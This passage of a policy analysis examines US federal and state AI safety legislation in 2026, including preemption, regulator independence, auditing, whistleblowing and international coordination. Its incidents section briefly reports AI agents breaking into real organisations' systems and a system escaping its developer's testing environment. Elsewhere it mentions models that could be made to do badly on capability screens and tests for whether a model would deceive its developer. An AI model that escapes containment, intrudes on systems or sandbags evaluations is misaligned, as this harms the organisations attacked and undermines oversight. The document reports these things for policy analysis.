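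The bill's largest addition is the power to suspend a model. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and explain the finding in writing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk. This would give developers some protection against improvised orders, though the bill might not have prevented Lutnick's June order to Anthropic, which cited other grounds.

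In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The word "new" could mean either obligations that states create after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 unaffected, or any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, as does the clause, which forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws. A company might still have to litigate for years to find out which reading applies.

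States would keep their generally applicable laws, including the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes California has used to sue OpenAI. They could also protect children from harmful chatbots and decide which AI systems their agencies buy. A state could therefore require safety tests for the models it buys, even if it couldn't require them for every model on sale.

State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties too, but with less independence than they have now. If the US attorney general sued a developer over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it, seek only weak remedies, and block state cases over the same violation while the federal case lasted.

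Reactions to the bill were mixed even among people who want strong oversight. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel. The June draft had protected employees throughout the AI industry, but the July bill dropped those protections. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also raised the concern that the bill would displace the state laws while its own provisions "might not survive review". If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, neither the federal duties nor the displaced state laws would apply.

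The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. Whether it would erode oversight would depend mostly on what the Commerce Department did next. If the department wrote demanding rules and enforced them, the public would gain a good deal from the exchange. If it wrote weak rules or failed to enforce them, no state could fill the gap, whereas New York can now act even if California's attorney general is lax.

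### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a new summary that replaced the clause with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. Trahan's office promised the full text later (Targeted News Service), but it had not appeared by 29 November.

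A floor largely removes the danger that a federal law would weaken state oversight, but it can be hard to tell whether the state or federal law is stricter. Suppose the federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and covers 40 incidents a year, while a state gives them three days but covers only ten of those incidents. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it has to decide whether speed matters more than coverage. If it compares them rule by rule, the developer must report the ten incidents to the state within three days and all 40 to the federal government within 15. Comparing rule by rule protects more people and is simpler to apply, but Congress would have to specify it in the text, which is one reason the missing draft matters.

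A federal floor also gives companies less of what they wanted from preemption, because each state could still add its own requirements. Companies would benefit only if the federal standard were high enough that most states saw no need to add to it. Butler suggests something like this; he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle any direct conflicts.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

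AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, and the disclosures gave legislators a new argument for imposing duties on AI companies. In the sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act, released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The argument helped her defend the new duties while her party's president preferred light regulation.

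The incidents' influence on this legislation is easy to overstate, because much of the work came before the attack on Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, more than a month before the attack. California and New York enacted their frontier laws in 2025. Illinois enacted its law in July, but Trahan's office had already listed an Illinois law among those the June draft would affect, so legislators there must have agreed on most of it before the attack. The states were responding to predicted dangers and following one another's example.

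The incidents had a clearer effect on enforcement and federal politics. California's suit against OpenAI grew out of the Hugging Face attack. In November, House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress's response. Democrats and outside groups also put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their list of subjects to investigate.

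Major technology firms were already lobbying Congress in May for a national standard that would preempt state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, thought large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Developers can sincerely want safety rules and also prefer one regulator to fifty, so we can't tell from their calls for federal action which reason mattered more.

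In its voluntary September accord with companies, the White House encouraged outside audits, which are more intrusive than incident reports, although the same administration had earlier called Utah's bill unfixable. The accord cannot preempt state laws. Its main risk for the states is political, because opponents of state laws can cite it as a substitute. Congress could then remove binding duties while developers remained free to abandon the voluntary ones.

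### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, full control of six more states, and attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. States may therefore pass and enforce more AI laws, and more of them may be willing to fight the federal government in court.

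Polls seem to conflict on whether AI affected the results of the 2026 elections. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Yet Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) that only 1% of respondents to a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

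These results can all be true because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who chose a candidate mainly over the cost of living could still call data centres a major factor. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

None of the polls covered safety frameworks or preemption. Voters sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but earlier CBS polling linked this opposition to concerns about resources and the environment, so the votes do not necessarily reflect views on risks such as biological weapons. CBS did find that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres. The election gave Democrats a reason to be tough on AI companies but little evidence of what voters want them to require.

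The new majority's plans are still vague. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own authority over AI. A similar plan is also uncertain in the Senate, where Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader after defeating a rival who had supported a joint committee. Either committee could investigate developers but couldn't impose duties on them without a new law.

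The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A Democratic version would then need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate and the Democrats are four short. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each house to override him, which on current numbers means at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans also can't pass strong preemption without Democrats.

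If neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force. Fiefia doubted in December that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. For now, the difficulty of passing a federal law protects state laws from preemption but prevents stronger federal rules.

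### Why most of the attempts failed

Competition with China explains the arguments for preemption better than it explains which laws its supporters attacked. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of laws could hurt the "global competitiveness" of American AI. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Officials who mainly feared falling behind China should have concentrated on rules that delay the training or release of powerful models, but the moratorium also covered hiring software and imitations of singers' voices. None of the three frontier laws makes a developer wait before releasing a model, and Utah's bill did not either. Officials worried about competition could still have opposed a modest law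 as the first step toward a stricter one.

Company interests fit the pattern somewhat better. An association such as CCIA, whose members sell many kinds of AI product, benefits from removing laws on all of them. It opposed Connecticut's broad AI law in committee in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed the law. xAI sued over Colorado's act. However, there is no public evidence that a company asked for the Utah letter, and the industry was not united, since Anthropic had opposed the moratorium. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. The act would have given CCIA's members much of the uniformity they wanted, but also many new duties.

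The attempts failed for legal and political reasons that had little to do with the merits of either side's argument. The executive branch could threaten and sue states, but it had no federal statute that preempted their laws. Congress could have passed one, but its broadest proposal drew too much opposition, including from Republicans who wanted to protect children, musicians or their own states' authority. Later bills gained wider support by adding federal duties, but the duties that won over supporters of strict rules made preemption less attractive to its original backers.

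Pressure worked best before a state had passed a law. Utah's legislators could let a bill die, whereas a California governor who gave up SB 53 would have had to persuade the legislature that had recently passed it to repeal it. The official record is a poor measure of the administration's influence, because legislators in other states may have read about the Utah letter and never introduced a bill. Fiefia's second attempt, in the session that begins in January 2027, will show whether the same objection still sways Republican senators as much after a year of AI break-ins and a lost election.

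## Safeguards within domestic institutions

State AI laws that survive in Congress will still do little if politicians can punish the officials who enforce them, or if those officials can't find out what developers are doing. Legislators can protect regulators from these problems in several ways, but each has drawbacks. In June 2026, the Supreme Court took one of the oldest protections away from at least one federal agency, and probably from many more.

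### Protection from dismissal

An official who enforces a rule against a powerful company may lose their job for it. Congress used to guard against this by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that his only stated reason was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had limited such dismissals. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies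 long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, so that the president can answer to the people. He has a point, because protection from dismissal would also shield a commissioner who favoured the industry.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as precarious. The Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them on the government's behalf as executive power. A federal AI regulator would need some of these powers, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders from being fired without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because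 of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice Roberts did allow Congress to create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could therefore have an independent office test AI models and publish the results, much as the Government Accountability Office examines federal spending. An agency under the president would decide how to respond to the results. The president could ignore a bad result but would find it harder to suppress.

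The Congressional Research Service also discusses voting rules. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would let the minority block decisions to weaken a rule, but it would also let them block enforcement. If the president dismissed both minority members, the other three couldn't act at all. Something similar happened to the National Labor Relations Board. It lost its quorum when Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, and it couldn't decide cases for most of that year.

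A president who wanted weak oversight might be content with a paralysed commission. A four-vote rule therefore works best when the statute itself imposes duties on developers, because those duties still apply when the commission can't act. If developers have no duties until the commission writes them, a paralysed commission leaves them without oversight.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the federal government, so states can still protect their own regulators. California, New York and Illinois also elect their attorneys general, so a governor can't dismiss them for suing a developer. But an industry can spend to defeat an elected attorney general.

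### Funding, pay and the revolving door

A company that can't get a law repealed can still lobby legislators to cut the budget of the office that enforces it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reduces this risk by charging each large developer a "pro rata share" of what the state's emergency management agency expects to spend on the law, plus any deficit from earlier years. If the agency needs $6 million and six developers split the cost equally, each pays $1 million. If one developer leaves, the other five pay $1.2 million each, and the agency still collects $6 million.

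Fees are more dangerous when the companies that pay them can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, got its funding from fees on the banks it supervised, and a bank could switch to or from the office by changing its legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, and the office was slow to act on its risky lending. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Developers have no such choice in Illinois, where one agency collects the fee from everyone the law covers.

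Fees may also come with conditions. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. The money let the agency hire more reviewers, but it accepted review deadlines in return. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If the researchers were right, the harm came from the deadlines rather than the fees, and an AI law could require fees without setting deadlines.

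Politicians can interfere with fee income too. California's AI auditor law, AB 1405, charges auditors fees, but the Legislature must appropriate the money before officials can spend it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Even funding that needs no yearly vote offers little protection when a president can appoint someone who won't use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without such a vote, but in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next payment, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

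Higher pay addresses the shortage of experts that weakened the Minerals Management Service. Paying 30 specialists $300,000 a year more than a normal government salary would cost $9 million a year, or $1.5 million for each of six developers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be paying 0.015% of that revenue. Congress freed the Securities and Exchange Commission from the ordinary federal pay scale in 2002 for similar reasons. The greater difficulty is political, because other civil servants with demanding jobs would earn far less.

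Developers can pay more than a government, and officials who hope to work for a developer may go easy on it. The evidence is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An official who decides whether a developer's model passes a test is more like a patent examiner than an SEC lawyer.

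A waiting period before officials can join a developer whose models they have tested would target that conflict of interest. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would go further, but it would deter many good candidates, because AI specialists have few employers outside it. California softened a rule for private auditors before enacting it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the enacted version bars them only during the audit. They still can't audit work for which they were materially responsible as the company's employees in the previous 12 months.

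### Information from inside the laboratory

A company that reports a dangerous incident risks lawsuits and lost customers. If it expects a report to cost $20 million, a $1 million fine for not reporting isn't enough to make it report, even if the state always finds out. Illinois lowers the cost of reporting by exempting incident reports from its freedom of information law, but this leaves the public less informed. The state also accepts reports from members of the public. Developers can't wait for an internal investigation to end, because they must report within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

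Employees often know about misconduct before anyone outside the company does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases that the company did not reveal itself, employees revealed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees revealed 41% of cases in healthcare, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The rewards probably explain some of that difference, though healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways.

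Illinois offers no such reward. Its law forbids retaliation and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw colleagues falsify a test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Even if Illinois paid 30% of a $1 million penalty, the $300,000 might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Larger rewards would attract more reports, including false ones, and give employees a reason to go to the state before letting the company fix the problem.

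A legal right of access lets a regulator examine a model without the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and the institute could not compel it to. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act. Such a right also means that evaluators don't need to soften critical reports to keep their access. But the government then needs secure facilities, because a model's weights could be stolen from any place that holds them.

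Despite its refusal, Anthropic has proposed compulsory testing. Under a framework it published in June, governments would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). Those duties would also apply to its rivals.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit can give a regulator expertise it lacks, but the auditor may depend on the company. The arrangements adopted or promised in 2026 all leave much of the choice to developers.

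| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer can hire an organisation that the state has designated as competent | The law sets no general duty to publish an audit |
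| California AB 1405 | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors can sell audits of compliance with state law | Normally the developer, from among registered auditors | The developer |
| Companies' embedded-evaluator pledges | No | Left to the company | Left to the company |

The Illinois General Assembly included rules on auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The audit checks whether the developer has kept to its own safety framework and the law's disclosure rules, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Developers' duty to have a framework also begins in 2028.

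California's SB 813 helps developers and courts identify competent auditors. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire one. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that the developer had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit and to prefer a thorough one that a court will take seriously.

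An earlier version of the bill would have created a permanent AI standards and safety commission, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law gives the work to an existing agency. This will cost less, but the agency has many other duties.

AB 1405 is meant to keep bad auditors out of the market. Under the bill, auditors can't review their own work, must disclose gaps in the evidence they received, and can't punish employees who report misconduct to the state. Industry associations including TechCA opposed an early version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that a later draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a large sum for a registry when California doesn't require frontier developers to be audited.

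An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on who should choose the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

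The experiment changed several things at once, so a legislature can't tell from it whether assigning auditors would be enough on its own. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a test of whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Still, Illinois could try the same approach by collecting audit fees centrally and assigning auditors itself. The main drawback would be a poorer match between auditor and developer, since few firms have the skills and security to examine a frontier model.

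Embedded evaluators would work inside a company throughout the year instead of visiting once a year. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator working there daily could notice that a test had been shortened before the model was released, whereas an annual auditor might find out months later.

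Daily contact can also make evaluators too friendly with the people they watch. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps examiners inside large banks, and in 2009 it asked the finance professor David Beim why it had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. He found that staff were too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though some of what they had learned would be lost. A pledge also has no legal force, so a company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

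### A right to act for public-interest groups

Giving a regulator more information won't help if developers have persuaded it to do nothing. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a public-interest group receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. A company would then gain little from winning over the regulator, because the group could still bring a case. Since a company might also win over the group, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

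Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a citizen can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Illinois's AI law, by contrast, rules out private lawsuits and leaves its main penalties to the attorney general.

Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to let public interest groups see the regulator's information and sue companies would be harder to apply to AI than to river pollution. Incident reports may describe how a model helped with a weapon, so a state couldn't give them to any group that asked. It could restrict them to a few vetted groups, but officials would then be choosing their own critics. A zealous group might sue over trivial breaches, and companies would then write less down. A modest version would let a vetted group read the reports and ask the attorney general to bring a case. If the case didn't go ahead, the attorney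 general would have to explain why in writing.

The experts whom Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed about industry influence also recommended more technical expertise in government, funding for AI research that doesn't come from AI companies, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymakers for civil society. These are informed opinions that nobody has tested on AI policy. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments suggests that access matters more than evidence, since civil society groups already cite more sources than businesses do.

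SB 813 takes a small step toward broader participation. The working groups that help set standards for auditors must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but officials need to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". Competitors may expose one another's self-serving claims, but not when they all want the same answer.

### Keeping rules up to date

Scheduled reviews make it harder to ignore that a law has fallen out of date. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must report yearly on the state's frontier AI law and recommend any updates, but opponents can block an update by keeping the legislature from acting. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold itself, and opponents must win a vote in the European Parliament or the Council to stop it.

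Legislators can also base developers' duties on what a model can do instead of how much computing power its developer used. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, 15 of them above the compute threshold. Six of the 40 are dangerous, and three of those six are below the threshold. If a full inspection costs $1 million, inspecting every model above the threshold costs $15 million and finds three of the dangerous ones. Screening all 40 at $50,000 each would cost $2 million. If the screening flagged the six dangerous models and four harmless ones, fully inspecting those ten would bring the total to $12 million and find all six dangerous models.

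A capability trigger gives developers a reason to make their models score badly on the screening test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and change them often, which requires expertise that many regulators lack. A compute threshold is cruder but easier to check, so a law could use both and require inspection of any model that meets either condition.

Duties can also disappear through delay. When an American agency cancels or postpones a rule, courts can require it to give good reasons. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, which manufacturers had fought for years. Two years later the Supreme Court found this decision inadequately explained, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The agency issued a new rule in 1984. Congress can still impose such procedures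 on agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, because the Supreme Court has never questioned them. But Congress itself can postpone a duty without explaining why.

Overlapping authority protects against a failure at one level of government. A federal floor like the one in the revised FRONTIER Act would preserve that overlap. Illinois can let developers comply with its law by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also requires independent audits. If the federal standard later becomes too weak to qualify, the state must update its guidance, and developers would have to follow Illinois's own rules again. A developer that relies on the federal standard and breaks it also violates the Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could act if federal officials didn't.

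### Rules that are hard to correct

A safeguard that stops a harmful change may also stop a useful one. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance each year that politicians try to weaken an AI law, which would harm the public by 10 points if they succeeded. There is also a 30% chance that the law needs a correction worth 4 points. A veto, such as a supermajority requirement, stops 80% of the harmful changes and half of the corrections. The table shows the expected yearly result, both for this case and for one in which faster technical change makes corrections necessary in 90% of years.

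| How often the law needs correcting | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of years | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 90% of years | +1.6 | +1.4 |

The veto is worthwhile in the first case and slightly harmful in the second, even though politicians are equally likely to attack the law in both. Because AI changes quickly, the second case may be more realistic for technical details such as a compute threshold. But the duty to report incidents needs few corrections, so legislators could protect it more firmly.

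One apparent compromise would let a regulator tighten a rule quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen it. That would make rules harder for lobbyists to weaken, but it would also preserve mistakes, such as a compute threshold that has come to cover many harmless models.

Some laws include a sunset clause, which ends them on a fixed date unless legislators renew them. This forces a review, but it also lets opponents end a law by preventing a vote. The federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023, and inspections stopped, after a senator blocked quick passage of an extension that the House had approved 409 to 1 days earlier. A clause that required a review but kept the law in force would have avoided this.

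### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different solution in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would check the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that failed. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper and better methods. The regulators could also pay market salaries and update tests without waiting for a legislature.

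Under Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance, developers could choose to meet a licensed body's standards in return for protection from some lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. If the government found the body negligent, it could revoke the licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose the protection. This would give developers a reason to choose a careful body. SB 813 began as a similar scheme, but the enacted version replaced the legal protection with an audit that courts may consider.

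The main objection is that private regulators may compete by being lenient. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and customers tended not to return to a garage that had failed their car. Boeing's delegated certification is a related warning, though the employees who acted for the government worked for Boeing.

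Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring results. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare to measure. If developers under a strict regulator had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and those under a lax one had a 5% chance, the strict regulator would have a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 77% for the lax regulator. In most cases the two records would look identical. To tell the regulators apart, the government would have to test models itself, which would require much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to supply.

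Ball's penalty might also be hard to use. If one private body certified the four largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and an official who feared the effect on the economy might give the body another warning instead.

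## Measures that reduce outside pressure

When a rival has weaker AI rules, a government can reduce what its country loses by applying its own rules to foreign companies or by getting other governments to adopt similar ones. It can also try to slow the rival down. Independent auditors and well-paid inspectors help a country enforce its rules, but they don't reduce this loss.

### The same duties for every model on sale

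Suppose a safety law requires developers to monitor for misuse, which adds $10 to the $100 a year they spend serving each customer. If the law binds only companies based in the country, a foreign rival can serve the same customers for $100. If it binds everyone who sells a model there, both companies spend $110, and the law gives the rival no cost advantage. The country can pass this kind of market-access rule without any other government's consent.

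The rule protects the home developer only in its home market. In a third country without the rule, the rival's cost is $100 again. The home developer could switch off monitoring for its customers there, but a criminal abroad could then use the model against people at home. If the law requires monitoring of all customers, the developer has a $10 cost disadvantage in every foreign market without the rule. The remaining pressure depends on how much of the world market follows the rule. A developer that makes 40% of its sales at home faces rivals without the monitoring cost in the other 60% of its market. If countries with another 40% of its sales adopted the same rule, it would face such rivals in only 20%.

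A foreign developer could cheat by submitting a safeguarded version for testing and selling a different one. Regulators can look for this by buying access as ordinary customers and repeating some of the tests. They will find it harder to check whether the developer is meeting its duties about training or internal use, because the evidence is on computers abroad. The EU's AI Act is the leading example of a market-access rule for general-purpose models.

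Domestic rules and limits on market access have less effect on models that anyone can download. A company that publishes a model's weights may have no office, customers or revenue in a country where people use the model. If its worldwide revenue is low, most of the duties in California's SB 53 won't apply to it. Closing the market to that company wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models there. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so the Chinese models' share of the whole market is likely lower. But governments use these models too, and Singapore has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

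A government can put duties on the companies that host open-weight models or sell products built on them, since those companies have local customers. This could keep a bank from buying an untested model through a cloud provider, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running a copy on a private computer.

### Agreements among like-minded states

In 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss the frontier AI bill that Britain was then planning. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports their view that a domestic law could change what foreign developers do without claiming authority over them. Companies might follow British rules in other countries too (a "London Effect"), or other governments might copy the law. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so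 the law is probably more likely to be copied than to change companies' products worldwide.

For foreign developers, Caputo and colleagues recommended relying on credible assurances from regulators abroad but keeping the power to act directly in emergencies. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They also proposed free evaluations and safety certificates for open-weight developers. A developer that wants business customers would have a reason to accept, though one that doesn't care about certification could ignore the offer.

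They also saw an economic advantage for Britain. Much of its AI industry is likely to adapt or use models made elsewhere, so regulation would fall mainly on large foreign companies, while British businesses would get safer models. A country in this position risks less competitiveness by regulating but is more exposed to pressure from those companies' governments. Because Britain never published the bill, nobody has tested any of these ideas.

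Mutual recognition is a form of reliance on foreign assurances in which each country accepts the others' test results. If six countries each require a test that costs $5 million and takes 20 days, a developer that sells in all six pays $30 million, and waits 120 days if it has to take the tests one after another. With mutual recognition, it pays $5 million and waits 20 days for a test that is as strict as before.

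The developer would choose the most lenient of the six testers, as some shipowners choose lenient flag states. The other five countries could discourage this by repeating some of the tests. If each repeats one test in ten, chosen at random, any given result has a 41% chance of being checked at least once. They would also need the power to stop recognising a member whose results proved unreliable.

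Regulators can take a long time to trust one another's work. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the Food and Drug Administration didn't finish assessing the EU's national inspectorates until 2019. Each side kept the right to inspect for itself. AI regulators would have to judge one another's competence in the same way, but their testing methods are much less settled.

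Cooperation on AI had not gone that far by December 2026. The British and American institutes had tested models together, and a network of ten testing bodies founded in November 2024 had run joint exercises, but the network had no power to bind its members. Incident reports mostly stay with the agency that receives them. SB 53 allows California to pass its reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign regulators. If several countries required incident reports and shared them, they could easily catch a developer that reported an incident to one and hid it from another.

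China is also trying to influence which rules other countries adopt. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that if Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will export their models more easily and American companies will have higher costs. One Chinese safety benchmark includes a category for "sensitive politics". Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral rule-making, which it has tended to avoid because it sees this as limiting its sovereignty.

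### Duties that depend on other countries

A government that fears being the only strict one can impose a duty that applies only while its rival has a similar one. In the two-country game where leading is worth 4 points, each country does better by being lax, whatever the other does. If country A's law ties its rules to B's, B can no longer be lax while A stays strict. B then gets 10 points by being strict and 6 by being lax, so it should be strict.

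Conditional duties work only if A can see what B is doing. Suppose B keeps a strict law but secretly stops enforcing it, and A takes a year to find out and respond. B gains 2 points in the first year, then loses 4 in every later year, so after five years cheating leaves it 14 points worse off. But if A needs two years to find out, and B expects the race to be over in three, B gains 4 points and loses 4, so it has no reason to keep enforcing the law. Conditional duties are therefore less useful to governments that expect a short race.

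Each country might also wait for the other. If each country's duty takes effect only after the other's has, neither duty will ever take effect. The countries could instead agree on a common trigger. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect after at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

Another solution is to impose a basic duty on AI developers regardless of what other countries do, and a stricter one that takes effect only if other countries adopt comparable rules. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the 30% target, so the offer did not achieve its purpose, but the 20% target remained. If every duty in an AI law depended on other countries acting, developers would have no duties under it until they did.

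Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act contains a duty that becomes stricter when a foreign country adopts a duty of its own. Anthropic's scaling policy comes closer, since it commits the company to delay some models if all its close competitors have strong safeguards.

### Talks between the United States and China

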